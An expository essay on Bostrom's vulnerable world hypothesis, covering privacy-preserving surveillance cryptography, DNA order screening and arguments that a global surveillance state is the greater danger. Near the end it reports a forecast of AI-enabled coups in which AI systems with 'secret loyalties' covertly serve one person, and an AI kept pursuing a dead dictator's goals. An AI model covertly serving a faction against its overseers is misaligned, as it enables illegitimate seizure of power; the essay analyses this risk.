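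Ben Garfinkel (2018), a researcher on emerging technologies, made this case in a talk at an effective altruism conference. He describes two bad futures. In one, governments use ever more data to control people. In the other, surveillance fails to stop small groups from using cheap new weapons. People debating surveillance usually assume that avoiding one future means moving towards the other. Garfinkel thinks this trade-off is real but that better technology could shrink it. He adds that even people who don't care about privacy should want to shrink it, because others would reject a plan to put cameras in every home.

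His example is a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. Without any tools, the officer must either open the bag and see everything in it, or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a bomb-sniffing dog, the officer needs to open the bag only if the dog barks. The owner can see the dog and hear whether it barks, which makes the search harder to abuse. A perfect dog would reveal only whether there was a bomb, but real dogs make mistakes, so the privacy of the method depends on the dog's accuracy. If a dog barked at 1 per cent of harmless bags, officers would search 10,000 of every million innocent people they checked.

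Garfinkel expects software to take over much of the dog's role. A program can examine data that no human ever sees, and it can blur faces before an officer watches a video. Auditors can inspect one program more easily than thousands of officers, and they can measure its error rate, whereas nobody knows how often an individual officer's suspicions are right. Software also has no personal motive to spy on people. Staff at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, spied on former partners often enough that they had a nickname for it, "LoveInt". But automation makes narrow searches easier whatever the authorities are searching for, and Garfinkel also mentions cameras in some Chinese provinces that recognize jaywalkers and fine them automatically.

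### Structured transparency

Bostrom recommends structured transparency as a safeguard, and Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) develop a general theory of it in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. They define a system as having structured transparency to the extent that it enforces agreed standards about who should know what, when, and how they may use it. The secret ballot is an old example, because it lets everyone learn the result without learning how anyone else voted.

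Trask and colleagues trace the usual difficulty to three problems. The copy problem is that anyone who receives information can reuse it. The bundling problem is that people often cannot share one fact without sharing others. A driver's licence that proves someone's age also shows everything else printed on it, and a video that places a suspect in a street also shows everybody else who was there. The recursive oversight problem is that an overseer appointed to prevent misuse also gains access to the information, and so needs oversight too.

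The Panopticon has the bundling problem in an extreme form, since the authorities record everybody's whole day to learn one fact about each person.

A tax search that Garfinkel describes helps to explain what a better design would need. If one company reports a purchase and the supposed seller reports no matching sale, one of them may be committing fraud. Researchers published a protocol in 2015 that finds such mismatches without giving the tax office the companies' private records, and Garfinkel believed that the Estonian government had used it. Applied to this case, the five components that Trask and colleagues list are:

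- **Input privacy:** the computers that compare the accounts cannot read them.
- **Output privacy:** the tax office cannot work backwards from the list of mismatches to the accounts of honest companies.
- **Input verification:** the tax office can confirm that the figures really come from the companies concerned.
- **Output verification:** an auditor can confirm that the computers ran the agreed search correctly.
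- **Flow governance:** the parties with a stake in the information control who may change the search.

Without digital tools, verification usually means giving up privacy, because an auditor has to read the accounts to check them. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptography can greatly reduce this conflict. They think nobody can ever fully solve the copy problem, even with cryptography.

### How the mechanisms work

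Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or in transit, but somebody has to decrypt the data to use them. Computing on encrypted data removes the need to decrypt them first. Suppose two laboratories hold 12 and 30 grams of a controlled material, and a regulator wants only the total. The first laboratory splits 12 into 71, 88 and 53. It picks the first two numbers at random and chooses the third so that the sum, 212, ends in 12. The second splits 30 into 45, 19 and 66 in the same way. Three separate computers each receive one number from each laboratory, add the pair and output the last two digits, which gives 16, 7 and 19. These add up to 42, the correct total, and no computer has held either laboratory's figure.

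This is a small example of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result together without showing one another their data. Garfinkel (2017) discusses a related method, fully homomorphic encryption, which allows arbitrary computations on data that stay encrypted throughout. According to Trask and colleagues, homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, while multiparty computation needs less but requires the parties to exchange more messages.

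The example also shows that hiding the inputs is not enough, since either laboratory can subtract its own stock from the total of 42 to learn the other's. Differential privacy adds a controlled amount of random error to published results, which strictly limits what anyone can infer about a single record. It suits statistics better than searches for a particular culprit, which require an exact match.

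Authorities can split a secret key in the same way as the laboratories split their stocks. Three institutions can each hold one share, and decryption can require either all three shares or any two. Suppose each institution independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable in an emergency. Requiring all three shares keeps the risk of a corrupt decryption to 0.1 per cent but blocks about 14 per cent of urgent searches, which matters for a system that has to stop attacks. Requiring two raises the risk of a corrupt decryption to 2.8 per cent but blocks only 0.7 per cent of urgent searches. These figures are illustrative, and the institutions would not be independent if one government appointed the heads of all three.

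A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, you can prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again, and you say whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the balls differ but hasn't learned which ball is which colour. Microsoft's *Fighting Nuclear Proliferation with Cryptography* describes how researchers have applied the same idea to checking nuclear warheads without measuring their secret design.

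A surveillance agency could try to prove that it kept to its rules. Garfinkel cites a 2016 paper by Joshua Kroll, which showed that an organization can often prove to the public, without revealing the details, that it is still applying an approved procedure and that the procedure has certain formal properties, such as fairness. This weakens a common argument for secrecy, that criminals would evade a procedure if they knew how it worked. But the proof covers only the procedure the agency submits, so it cannot establish that the agency isn't running another one elsewhere.

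Audit logs record who searched for what and when. Designers can make them hard to falsify by adding to each entry a short code computed from the previous entry, so that changing an old record invalidates every later code. Anyone who kept a copy of a recent code could detect the change. A log doesn't prevent improper searches, and it deters them only if someone outside the agency reads it and has the power to punish misuse.

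### A search for one phone

To identify bank robbers known as the High Country Bandits, American investigators obtained records of the phones that had been near three banks they had robbed. The records included the phone numbers of about 150,000 people, nearly all of them innocent. Only one phone had been near all three banks at the right times. The FBI arrested its owner and later proved that he was one of the robbers.

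Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, designed a way to run this search without exposing bystanders. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016) built a faster version in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*. The method relies on encryption steps that give the same result in any order. In a toy version, an agency encrypts a number by raising it to a secret power and keeping the remainder after division by 23. If the phone number is 2, an agency with the secret power 3 turns it into 8, and a second agency with the secret power 5 turns 8 into 16. If the second agency goes first, it turns 2 into 9, and the first then turns 9 into 16. Two records of the same phone will therefore match once both agencies have encrypted them. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

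The search for the robber would run as follows:

1. The agencies retrieve the three lists in encrypted form. Every agency has a lock on every record, and the locks include random elements, so the same phone number looks different each time and nobody can match the lists yet.
2. The first agency removes its random lock from each record and adds a temporary one of the kind in the toy example, which always turns the same number into the same code. It still cannot read the numbers, because the other agencies' locks remain.
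3. The other agencies do the same in turn. Each record now has only temporary locks, and identical phone numbers have identical codes.
4. The agencies count the codes that occur in all three lists, without knowing any of the phone numbers.
5. If the count is about what they expected, they jointly decrypt those codes and nothing else. If it is much too large, any one agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can read the results until the agencies agree on a narrower warrant.

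In the robbery case, step 5 would have revealed one phone number. The agencies would also have learned how long the lists were and how many codes appeared in two of them, but not whose codes they were. Segal and colleagues ran the search on 150,000 encrypted records in 10.5 minutes, compared with 116.2 minutes for the original version.

The protection depends on the agencies remaining separate, because all of them together could decrypt every record. It also depends on how distinctive the pattern is. If three lists each held 50,000 people from a region of 5 million, and people moved about independently, about five people would appear on all three by chance. In a region of 1 million, about 125 would. Cryptography would protect everyone outside the match, but those 125 would still come under suspicion.

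Segal and colleagues extend the method to contact chaining, in which investigators look for a known suspect's associates. If the average person phones 30 others, a search that extends three calls from the suspect takes in about 27,000 people (30 × 30 × 30). One call to a popular pizza restaurant links the suspect to all its other customers. Their protocol gathers these 27,000 identities in encrypted form in under two minutes. Investigators can then compare them with another encrypted list and decrypt only the identities that appear on both.

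These are searches for people who fit a pattern investigators already have. In the bank case, the pattern came from past crimes. Preventive policing needs a pattern before the first attack, so somebody has to work out which actions distinguish a plotter from a chemist, a student or a hobbyist, and cryptography doesn't help with that.

### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen reached a similar position by way of Bostrom's paper. In his 2023 notes on it, he called Bostrom's proposal an extreme solution but thought it worth asking whether a surveillance system could enhance liberty. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) sets two conditions for provably beneficial surveillance. The surveillance and the policing based on it would have to be compatible with liberal values or strengthen them, and be sufficient to prevent catastrophic threats to society.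 "Provably" means with strong guarantees rather than mathematical proof throughout, since nobody can prove a theorem about how officials will behave.

Nielsen sees this as an extension of search warrants, habeas corpus and the separation of powers, which all let a state investigate people while limiting what it can do to them. He wants institutions that can monitor and audit one another and have an incentive to expose one another's abuses. He takes his model of benign watching from the urban theorist Jane Jacobs, who argued in 1961 that "eyes on the street" help keep cities safe because many different people notice when something is wrong.

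He finds some encouragement in how badly designed most existing surveillance is, because many obvious improvements remain untried. Agencies have usually built their systems with little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among bodies with different motives. He also observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet companies like Apple seem to have done much less harm with their knowledge. He doesn't offer Apple or the NSA as a model, and he leaves open what would explain the difference. If the reason is courts, elections and a free press rather than the design of the systems, the same systems could do great harm in a country without those institutions.

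In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) proposes provably beneficial surveillance, which by definition does not lead to totalitarianism. Many people tell him that sufficiently pervasive surveillance always does. He is right that this objection cannot apply to a system that meets his definition, but whether any real system could meet it remains open. He wants humane values "by design", because a system that relies on a trusted authority has a single point of failure and invites authoritarianism. Asked whether such a design is possible, he replies, "Not with current understanding." His proposal is therefore a research programme rather than a finished alternative to the Panopticon.

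He gives two reasons for pursuing it anyway. One is that countries are already sliding into surveillance in response to crises, often with systems designed by law enforcement. The other is the danger of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is that it would give people power and make dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not the AI itself escapes control. Safeguards in one AI system do not stop somebody else from building another without them, so he also looks for protection outside the AI systems themselves.

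### Screening orders for DNA

Monitoring intrudes least when it covers a bottleneck, a step that a dangerous project must go through and that most people never come near. DNA synthesis is the main working example. A customer sends a company a digital sequence, and the company makes the DNA and posts it back. The process is simple enough that school and university students use it every year in iGEM, an international competition to engineer organisms. The same service could help someone build a dangerous pathogen, but companies can check each order before they fill it, without putting a camera in the customer's home.

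According to Nielsen, the law regulated synthetic biology surprisingly little as of 2024, and screening of DNA orders was largely voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, carried out roughly 80 per cent of DNA synthesis and had agreed on minimum standards. They screened their customers and compared each order with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens. If somebody without permission ordered a sequence too similar to a listed pathogen, the company refused the order and reported it to law enforcement. The consortium has members in many countries, but it is incorporated in California and has set its standards mainly in response to the concerns of the US Department of Health and Human Services. Nielsen therefore regards the arrangement as partly an extension of American power.

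His description dates from December 2024, when he expected the standards to become stronger, so it cannot be relied on for the rules in force two years later. Published standards also do not show what companies actually do. Measuring compliance would require sending unannounced test orders to many suppliers and counting both the hazardous orders they filled and the harmless ones they delayed.

Nielsen considered the screening in use in 2024 rudimentary and easy to evade. Screening by similarity works best for known pathogens and becomes less useful as biologists learn to design organisms that don't resemble them. He compared the problem to showing the Manhattan Project to a nineteenth-century military leader, who would have noticed its scale and secrecy but could not have understood what it was for. Safety therefore depends less on any one algorithm than on whether defenders learn faster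 than attackers.

When monitoring covers 80 per cent of the market, the chance of stopping an attack can be much lower than 80 per cent, because attackers can choose to order from the remaining suppliers. This is less of a problem if those suppliers are hard to use for other reasons.

Screening creates its own hazards. A list of the most dangerous sequences would be useful to an attacker. Consortium members in 2024 also kept records of every order for at least eight years, and the standards did not require them to encrypt the records or ever delete them. A company could learn a great deal about its customers' plans from those records, which are also an attractive target for spies.

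SecureDNA, a collaboration of biologists and cryptographers, designed a system to deal with these problems. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. It uses a technique they call multi-party oblivious hashing. A hash is a short code computed from a longer piece of data. "Oblivious" means that the sequence stays hidden from the computers that help produce the code, and "multi-party" means that several of them must take part. The system can then compare codes instead of sequences, much as the agencies in the bank search compare encrypted phone numbers. Baum and colleagues report that the system is fast and has a negligible rate of false alarms. This low rate prevents delays for honest customers, but it does not measure how many dangerous orders get through.

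Kevin Esvelt, a biologist in the collaboration, is especially concerned with protecting the list. Esvelt's *Securing Global DNA Synthesis and LLMs Against Risky Hazards* proposes a trustworthy system that can receive dangerous knowledge privately and use it to prevent harm without disclosing it to fallible people. Nielsen describes a further proposal in which companies would keep an encrypted copy of each order that neither they nor the screening service could routinely read. If a new pandemic agent appeared, an outside authority could supply a key that worked like a search warrant and check whether the agent matched a past order.

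This would help investigators find the source of an outbreak and perhaps prevent a second release, but it would not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. The encryption prevents a central screening service from learning what every laboratory in the world is working on, but the company that makes the DNA must still know the sequence.

Customer checks can assess whether a buyer has a good reason for an order, which sequence screening cannot. Some scientists need dangerous sequences to develop vaccines, so a ban on selling them would also block useful research. Monitoring these scientists' laboratories more closely would affect few people, who have chosen a sensitive job and are also the people most able to cause harm. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped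 with the investigation. Nielsen points out that the government had trained him and given him access to anthrax as part of its own defence programme. The case means that approved users need monitoring as well as strangers, though it does not show that biodefence programmes do more harm than good.

### When there is no bottleneck

Bottlenecks help only while some necessary ingredient, service or skill remains scarce. Real nuclear weapons require a scarce material, while Bostrom's "easy nukes" do not. DNA synthesis falls between these cases, though this can change. Nielsen expects screening to fail eventually because of rogue suppliers, organizations outside the consortium or machines that small groups can build themselves. He therefore treats it as one of several layers of protection.

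If a bottleneck disappears, defenders of narrow monitoring might find another scarce step to monitor later in the process. If they cannot, they would have to monitor wherever people might be doing the work, which could include private homes. Such monitoring could cover every home and still reveal very little. For example, a sealed sensor in every kitchen could report only the chemical signature of one weapon, without sending sound or pictures.

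Supporters can reasonably say that a sensor that reports only one thing would be far better than the Panopticon, because there would be no recordings for an official to misuse. It would still observe just as many people, though, and their safety from abuse would depend on its continuing to report only that one thing. A government that had installed the sensor everywhere might need only a software update to make it report something else.

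### Who decides what the system searches for

Trask and colleagues concede that their tools are "morally agnostic", and write that an ideal flow of information raises the question "ideal for whom". They imagine a malevolent company that analyses people's online activity in perfectly encrypted form, never sees an individual record, and uses the results to manipulate those same people. Every privacy guarantee would hold while the company did what its users would want to prevent. Likewise, the protocol that finds a phone near three banks could find every phone at three demonstrations, and it would protect bystanders equally well in both cases.

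Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, raises a related objection in the debate over government access to encrypted data. Critics of such access often argue that criminals could also use any way in that the police have. Monteiro replies that this argument treats privacy as a form of security, so it has little force against protocols that aim to give the government access without weakening anyone's protection from others. If the protocols succeed, the security argument no longer applies, and people who still object must explain what is wrong with the access itself. Rogaway's claim in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work?* (2015) that "Cryptography rearranges power" offers one starting point. On that view, a search protocol can shift power towards the state even if it never leaks a bystander's name.

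A government can also order a system's operator to remove the protection. The blog post *Three questions about Apple, encryption, and the U.K* discusses a Washington Post report that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to build a way into its encrypted cloud backups. According to the report, the order demanded a blanket ability to read encrypted material rather than help with one account. The mathematics of the encryption was sound, but Apple maintained the product and was subject to the law. Officials could put similar pressure on the operator of a narrow monitoring system, and if the order were secret, the public might keep trusting guarantees that no longer held.

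Defenders reply that their claim was never about technology alone. Feigenbaum and Ford, in *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, say that technology combined with sound policy and the rule of law could give typical users much more privacy than they have now. In the bank case, for example, the FBI had the bystanders' numbers. HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?* asks whether Americans should have to trust every agent to obey, even if the FBI had promised to delete them. With the encrypted search, the agents would never have had those numbers. Segal and colleagues add that a communication system free of all surveillance is not a useful goal, since police and intelligence agencies will operate on every large network. They limit their proposal to records that companies already hold and do not support back doors into personal devices.

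Their openness principle addresses who chooses the search. It requires any process that uses private information about people not under suspicion to be public and unclassified, with its rules set out in laws that citizens can read and challenge. Agencies may keep the details of an investigation secret, but a secret process may use only public information and private information about suspects that the agency obtained through an open process under a warrant. A government that followed this principle could not quietly switch from searching for bank robbers to searching for demonstrators, because it would first have to change a public rule.

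Splitting the keys makes it harder in practice for a government to abandon the principle. In Segal and colleagues' design, all the key holders are government agencies, which a determined leader might bring under common control. For household energy data, Trask and colleagues suggest giving part of the control to consumer or privacy groups that are unlikely to conspire against the public. A leader who wanted a forbidden search would then have to win over these groups, seize their keys or build a second system, all of which would be harder to hide than a change of instructions within one agency.

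This reply works well for searches of phone records, where a refusal by the outside key holders might let a robber escape. It is weaker for the dangers Bostrom has in mind. Key holders who could block an improper search could also block an urgent one, and a government that believed a city was about to be destroyed would have a strong reason to override them. The pressure on them to give way would be greatest in such an emergency, when they would have little time to check whether the threat was real.

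## The case that the surveillance state is the greater danger

If officials override the safeguards on a monitoring system in an emergency, the next government inherits the system without them. Some critics of Bostrom think this is worse than the attacks the system would stop. They argue that even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, a state strong enough to stabilize a vulnerable world would be more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one.

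### How totalitarian regimes have ended

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, took this view more than a decade before Bostrom published his hypothesis. His chapter *The totalitarian threat* appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Caplan writes that totalitarian governments, which demand complete obedience from everyone they rule, killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He thinks they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to try to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A regime that wanted only to keep power might therefore kill far fewer people and be no easier to remove.

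The main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. In extracts from his chapter posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" survived less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao Zedong's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives.

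Caplan attributes the softening after a dictator's death to a dilemma over succession. A ruler who wants the system to outlive him needs successors who still believe in it. If he lets them see how people live in freer countries, some of them stop believing. If he shuts out influences from those countries, his own country falls dangerously far behind its rivals. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, cites Nikita Khrushchev as a successor who loosened the system by reversing many of Stalin's policies.

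Caplan asks whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. If totalitarianism always collapses quickly, it hardly counts as a global catastrophic risk. If the regimes fell through mistakes that later rulers could learn to avoid, it is one of the most important such risks. There are too few cases to tell, but North Korea is a reason not to be too optimistic. The Kim family has ruled for more than 75 years and has twice passed power from father to son, despite having a much richer and freer country next door. North Korea has fallen far behind South Korea, as Caplan's dilemma would predict, but the regime has survived.

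### What a world government would take away

These exits depend on people outside the regime, or on people inside it who can act without the ruler's knowledge. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, and Vietnam's army drove out the Khmer Rouge, who had killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years. A world government would face no foreign army. If it killed as large a share of its population, the toll would exceed the 15 per cent that Bostrom counts as civilizational devastation, which is the harm it was created to prevent.

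World government would also end the dilemma over succession. The ruler could keep every future leader ignorant of other ways to live, and the country would have no rival to fall behind. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* similarly argues that ordinary citizens can "vote with their feet" against bad policies only if they have somewhere else to go. East Germany lost so many people to the West that it built a wall to keep the rest in.

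Total surveillance would protect a government from opponents at home. People who want to resist a government have to find one another, talk and plan, and a system that could detect a bomb-maker's preparations could detect theirs. It could also expose a potential successor who had private doubts. The ruler would still die eventually, so Caplan thinks the greatest technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem. In a later version of its article, 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator might instruct an advanced AI system to keep pursuing his goals after his death, using error correction to stop those goals from drifting. This is speculation about future systems, but with such a system, a dictator's death would no longer end the worst of his rule, as Stalin's and Mao's deaths did.

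How much of this applies to Bostrom's global authority depends on how much it would govern. Since it would leave most matters to states, freer countries could survive under it, and people elsewhere could still compare their lives with those of their neighbours. But no state could defeat the authority in war, because it could force any state to comply. A dissident who fled abroad might also find similar sensors there, since Bostrom would not let any country opt out of the necessary monitoring.

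In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan quotes his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He calls this a guess and adds that he has never lost a night's sleep over it. The figure includes futures in which no world government forms, so the chance of lasting tyranny once one exists must be higher. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a world government forms, Caplan's figure implies about a 10 per cent chance that it would become a lasting tyranny (5 ÷ 50). If the chance that one forms is 20 per cent, the implied chance of lasting tyranny rises to 25 per cent.

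80,000 Hours estimates the risk at about 0.3 per cent over roughly the next century, based on a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule feasible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody then attempts it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. If that risk stayed the same for ten centuries, it would add up to about 3 per cent, which is not far from Caplan's 5. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since 80,000 Hours also counts a regime that entrenches itself in one large country. Both are guesses, so their closeness should not give anyone much confidence in either.

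According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan regards fascism and communism as movements that persuaded people of a grave danger that only great sacrifices could overcome. He fears that exaggerated predictions of doom will justify a world government in the same way, and warns those who want countries to unite against threats to humanity that "unification itself is the greater threat". This history is a good reason to examine such predictions closely, but it does not help to tell the false ones from the true. Britain's government also demanded great sacrifices in 1940, against a grave danger that was real.

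### Would an all-seeing state protect anyone?

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, grants for the sake of argument that the urn contains black balls. He still concludes that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall. States have been the main source of mass killing, and they built the nuclear arsenals. He therefore objects to protecting humanity by giving one state more power than any has ever had.

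Tabarrok's other objection is that a state that can watch everyone would be able to stop a pandemic but might not choose to. He compares this with farm subsidies. Economists have long known that these are wasteful, but nearly every country pays them because they benefit a small, politically active group. A government with total surveillance could stay rich and powerful without protecting its people from pandemics. It might even start one to keep its position.

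Defenders of Bostrom answer that he never assumes a government with the power to do good will use it. He says only that effective global governance would make some problems easy to solve, and "effective" may already imply that the institution has the right aims. This clears Bostrom of a logical mistake, but it doesn't answer Tabarrok's practical question, because anyone who builds such an institution still has to ensure that it has the right aims and keeps them.

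The comparison with farm subsidies is weaker for the largest dangers. A ruler loses little from wasteful subsidies, but a disease that killed billions could kill him too or wreck the economy he depends on, so he would mostly share his subjects' interest in preventing it. He would share that interest much less if the likely target were a distant region or a city full of his opponents.

The historical record also comes from a world in which only states had the means to kill millions. Bostrom worries that individuals could gain those means, and a century in which they lacked them is little evidence of what they would do with them. Tabarrok prefers to leave choices about technology to many separate decision-makers, so that competition constrains them and one person's mistake does not affect everyone. That works well when mistakes stay local, but in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario the danger is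 that so many people can decide for themselves.

### Repression and the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual, the few people willing to destroy civilization, mainly as a given that policing must handle. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković asks what makes people willing to do this. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of them and warns that expanded surveillance and policing could radicalize more, even if the authorities mean well.

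He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She is a Chinese astrophysics graduate who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade, and the military later recruits her for a secret radio base. By the time a message arrives from an alien civilization with a warning not to reply, she despises humanity, and she replies by inviting the aliens to invade.

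Ćirković presents his idea as an addition to Bostrom's policies rather than a refutation of them. He recommends working against totalitarian movements, deradicalizing people, and mapping future technologies to identify dangerous ones in advance. But his main illustration comes from a novel, so it cannot show how common the effect is. Even in the novel, Ye's chief collaborator is an American billionaire whose radicalism comes from environmentalism. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how many people would destroy civilization if they could, and nobody knows that number under any form of government.

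Suppose surveillance intercepts a share *s* of attackers, but resentment of it multiplies their number by *g*. The number who get through changes by a factor of *g* × (1 − *s*), so more attackers get through with surveillance than without it if *g* is greater than 1/(1 − *s*).

| Share of attackers intercepted | Growth in their number that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
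| 99% | 100 times |

A system that misses many attacks could easily do more harm than good, but a nearly perfect one could reduce the number of attacks even if it provoked a great deal of hatred. Bostrom's assumption about how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization also weakens the objection, because it implies that doubling the residual would raise the risk by only about 5 or 10 percentage points, roughly as much as halving it would lower the risk.

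The calculation treats all attackers as equally easy to catch, but Ye would have been harder to catch than most. She did her damage from inside a secret military base, with equipment the state had given her. A world of total surveillance would employ many people who knew how the monitoring worked and where it failed. If repression radicalized even a few of them, the share of attackers caught could fall while their number grew.

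### Who acts for humanity

A system might also serve the wrong people without anyone seizing it. Hobson and Corry (2023) examine this possibility in *Existential security*, a response to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who had proposed making humanity's survival the object of security policy. Sears called that policy framework "existential security", whereas Ord uses the term to mean lasting safety.

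Hobson and Corry start from securitization theory, which studies how political leaders justify exceptional measures. A leader declares that something valuable, usually the nation, faces a threat to its existence, and then claims powers that ordinary politics would not allow. Sears applied this logic to humanity instead of the nation. Hobson and Corry doubt that it works the same way at that scale, because humanity, unlike a nation, has no government that can even claim to speak for it. Somebody has to decide what humanity needs, and states that are already powerful are the most likely to do so. The danger is that a "global security elite" would pursue its own interests and call them humanity's. Hobson and Corry point out that people have often committed violence in the name of civilization.

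Hobson and Corry distinguish threats from risks. A threat, such as an approaching army, leads directly to harm, while a risk is a condition that makes later harm possible. If governments claim emergency powers against risks, they can apply those powers to anything that might contribute to a disaster, which could include most of biology and chemistry. Hobson and Corry call Bostrom's paper "the most dramatic indication to date" of where an uncritical embrace of security thinking may lead.

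They don't estimate how likely this is, and they leave open whether existential security would bring necessary collective action or erode normal politics. Their argument is most useful as an account of how power could shift without a coup. The DNA-screening consortium is a mild example, since it serves customers in many countries but set its standards mainly in response to one American department. Screening shaped by one country's interests may still make a person in Kenya or Brazil safer, but that person had no say in the rules and will have little say if the rules change.

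### Systems turned to other uses

Governments sometimes change the purpose of surveillance systems. Singapore's government promised residents that it would use data from TraceTogether, its Covid-19 contact-tracing programme, only for tracing contacts. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations under the existing law on criminal procedure. After public criticism, parliament limited this use to seven categories of serious crime. Nobody had seized control of the system, and many people would approve of using it to solve a murder. But the promise lasted less than a year, even in a state with working courts and an efficient civil service. Parliament's limit suggests that public pressure can contain such changes, at least where people can find out about them.

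The policing platform in Xinjiang, in north-western China, is a much graver case. After a series of deadly attacks, the Chinese government began what it called a campaign against violent terrorism in the region, which is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The authorities built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones, vehicles and official records. Police and other officials used a phone app to send information to the platform and receive instructions from it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app, examined its code with the security company Cure53, and published the results in 2019.

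The app had three main functions. It collected personal details, down to people's height and the colour of their cars, and linked them to identity numbers. It let officials report anything they found suspicious, and it sent them to investigate people the platform had flagged. The grounds for suspicion included using more electricity than normal, using a phone registered to somebody else, rarely talking to neighbours and often avoiding the front door. The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, among them WhatsApp and many programs for getting round censorship.

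Any of these could in principle be a clue to a bomb plot, but nearly everyone who does them is innocent, so a flag is weak evidence. Yet in one week in June 2017, after the platform flagged about 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang, officials sent more than 15,000 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its internment camps. These figures come from a leaked official bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019.

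Once the Chinese government had data on people in Xinjiang, it stretched the idea of preventing terrorism a long way. It searched for devout Muslims, people with relatives abroad and people who wanted privacy, and it detained them before they had done anything. Bostrom's preventive policing would also have to act before a crime, on clues that somebody in authority had chosen. Xinjiang does not show that every surveillance system ends this way. The government was authoritarian before it built the platform and remained in charge throughout, so no new group captured the system.

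### How many people a dictator needs

The platform in Xinjiang still needed a lot of labour, because officials had to visit homes, ask questions and enter the answers. The need for labour has always limited tyranny, because people who carry out orders can also ignore them, leak them or change sides. 80,000 Hours notes that military leaders have sometimes resisted orders they thought unjust, and that autonomous weapons would weaken this form of resistance.

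In 1989 the East German Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people, or one for every 180, plus a larger number of part-time informers. At the same ratio, a worldwide service would need about 45 million full-time staff. A version of Bostrom's Panopticon with one monitoring post for every thousand wearers would still need about 34 million. If software became good enough for one post to cover 100,000 wearers, the number would fall to about 340,000. These calculations describe an imaginary system, but they show how automation could shrink the workforce from the population of a large country to that of a city.

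In a 2025 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Centre for AI Strategy, argues that advanced AI could make such coups possible, mainly because the group would no longer need other people to take part. He is especially worried about "secret loyalties", where AI systems used across a government covertly serve one person. His claim is a forecast, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup.

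Automating surveillance would probably reduce small abuses, such as NSA employees spying on former partners. But it would also remove the people who might refuse to take part in a much larger abuse, and the larger abuse matters more for the risk of lasting tyranny.

The power to refuse may pass to the companies that supply the software. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department, which wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement that AI can automatically assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of any person's life.

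A supplier's refusal has the same weakness as an officer's, because the government can look for someone more willing. But the government has far fewer suppliers to persuade, since only a few companies make the most capable models, while a police force has thousands of members who might object. If the government built its own models, it would not need any supplier's agreement.

### Bostrom's replies

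Bostrom has two main answers to the charge that his remedy invites tyranny. The first is that the world is drifting towards more surveillance anyway. If so, a deliberately designed system should be compared with the surveillance that governments and companies will build without any plan to prevent catastrophe, rather than with a world of secure privacy, which may not be achievable. Xinjiang supports this point, since the Chinese government built its surveillance platform there without appealing to the vulnerable world hypothesis.

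This reply works better for surveillance than for global governance. If each country drifts towards surveillance separately, many people may live under intrusive governments, but there will still be foreign armies, freer neighbours and places of refuge. A global authority with the power to enforce monitoring everywhere would remove some of these, and no existing trend makes such an authority inevitable.

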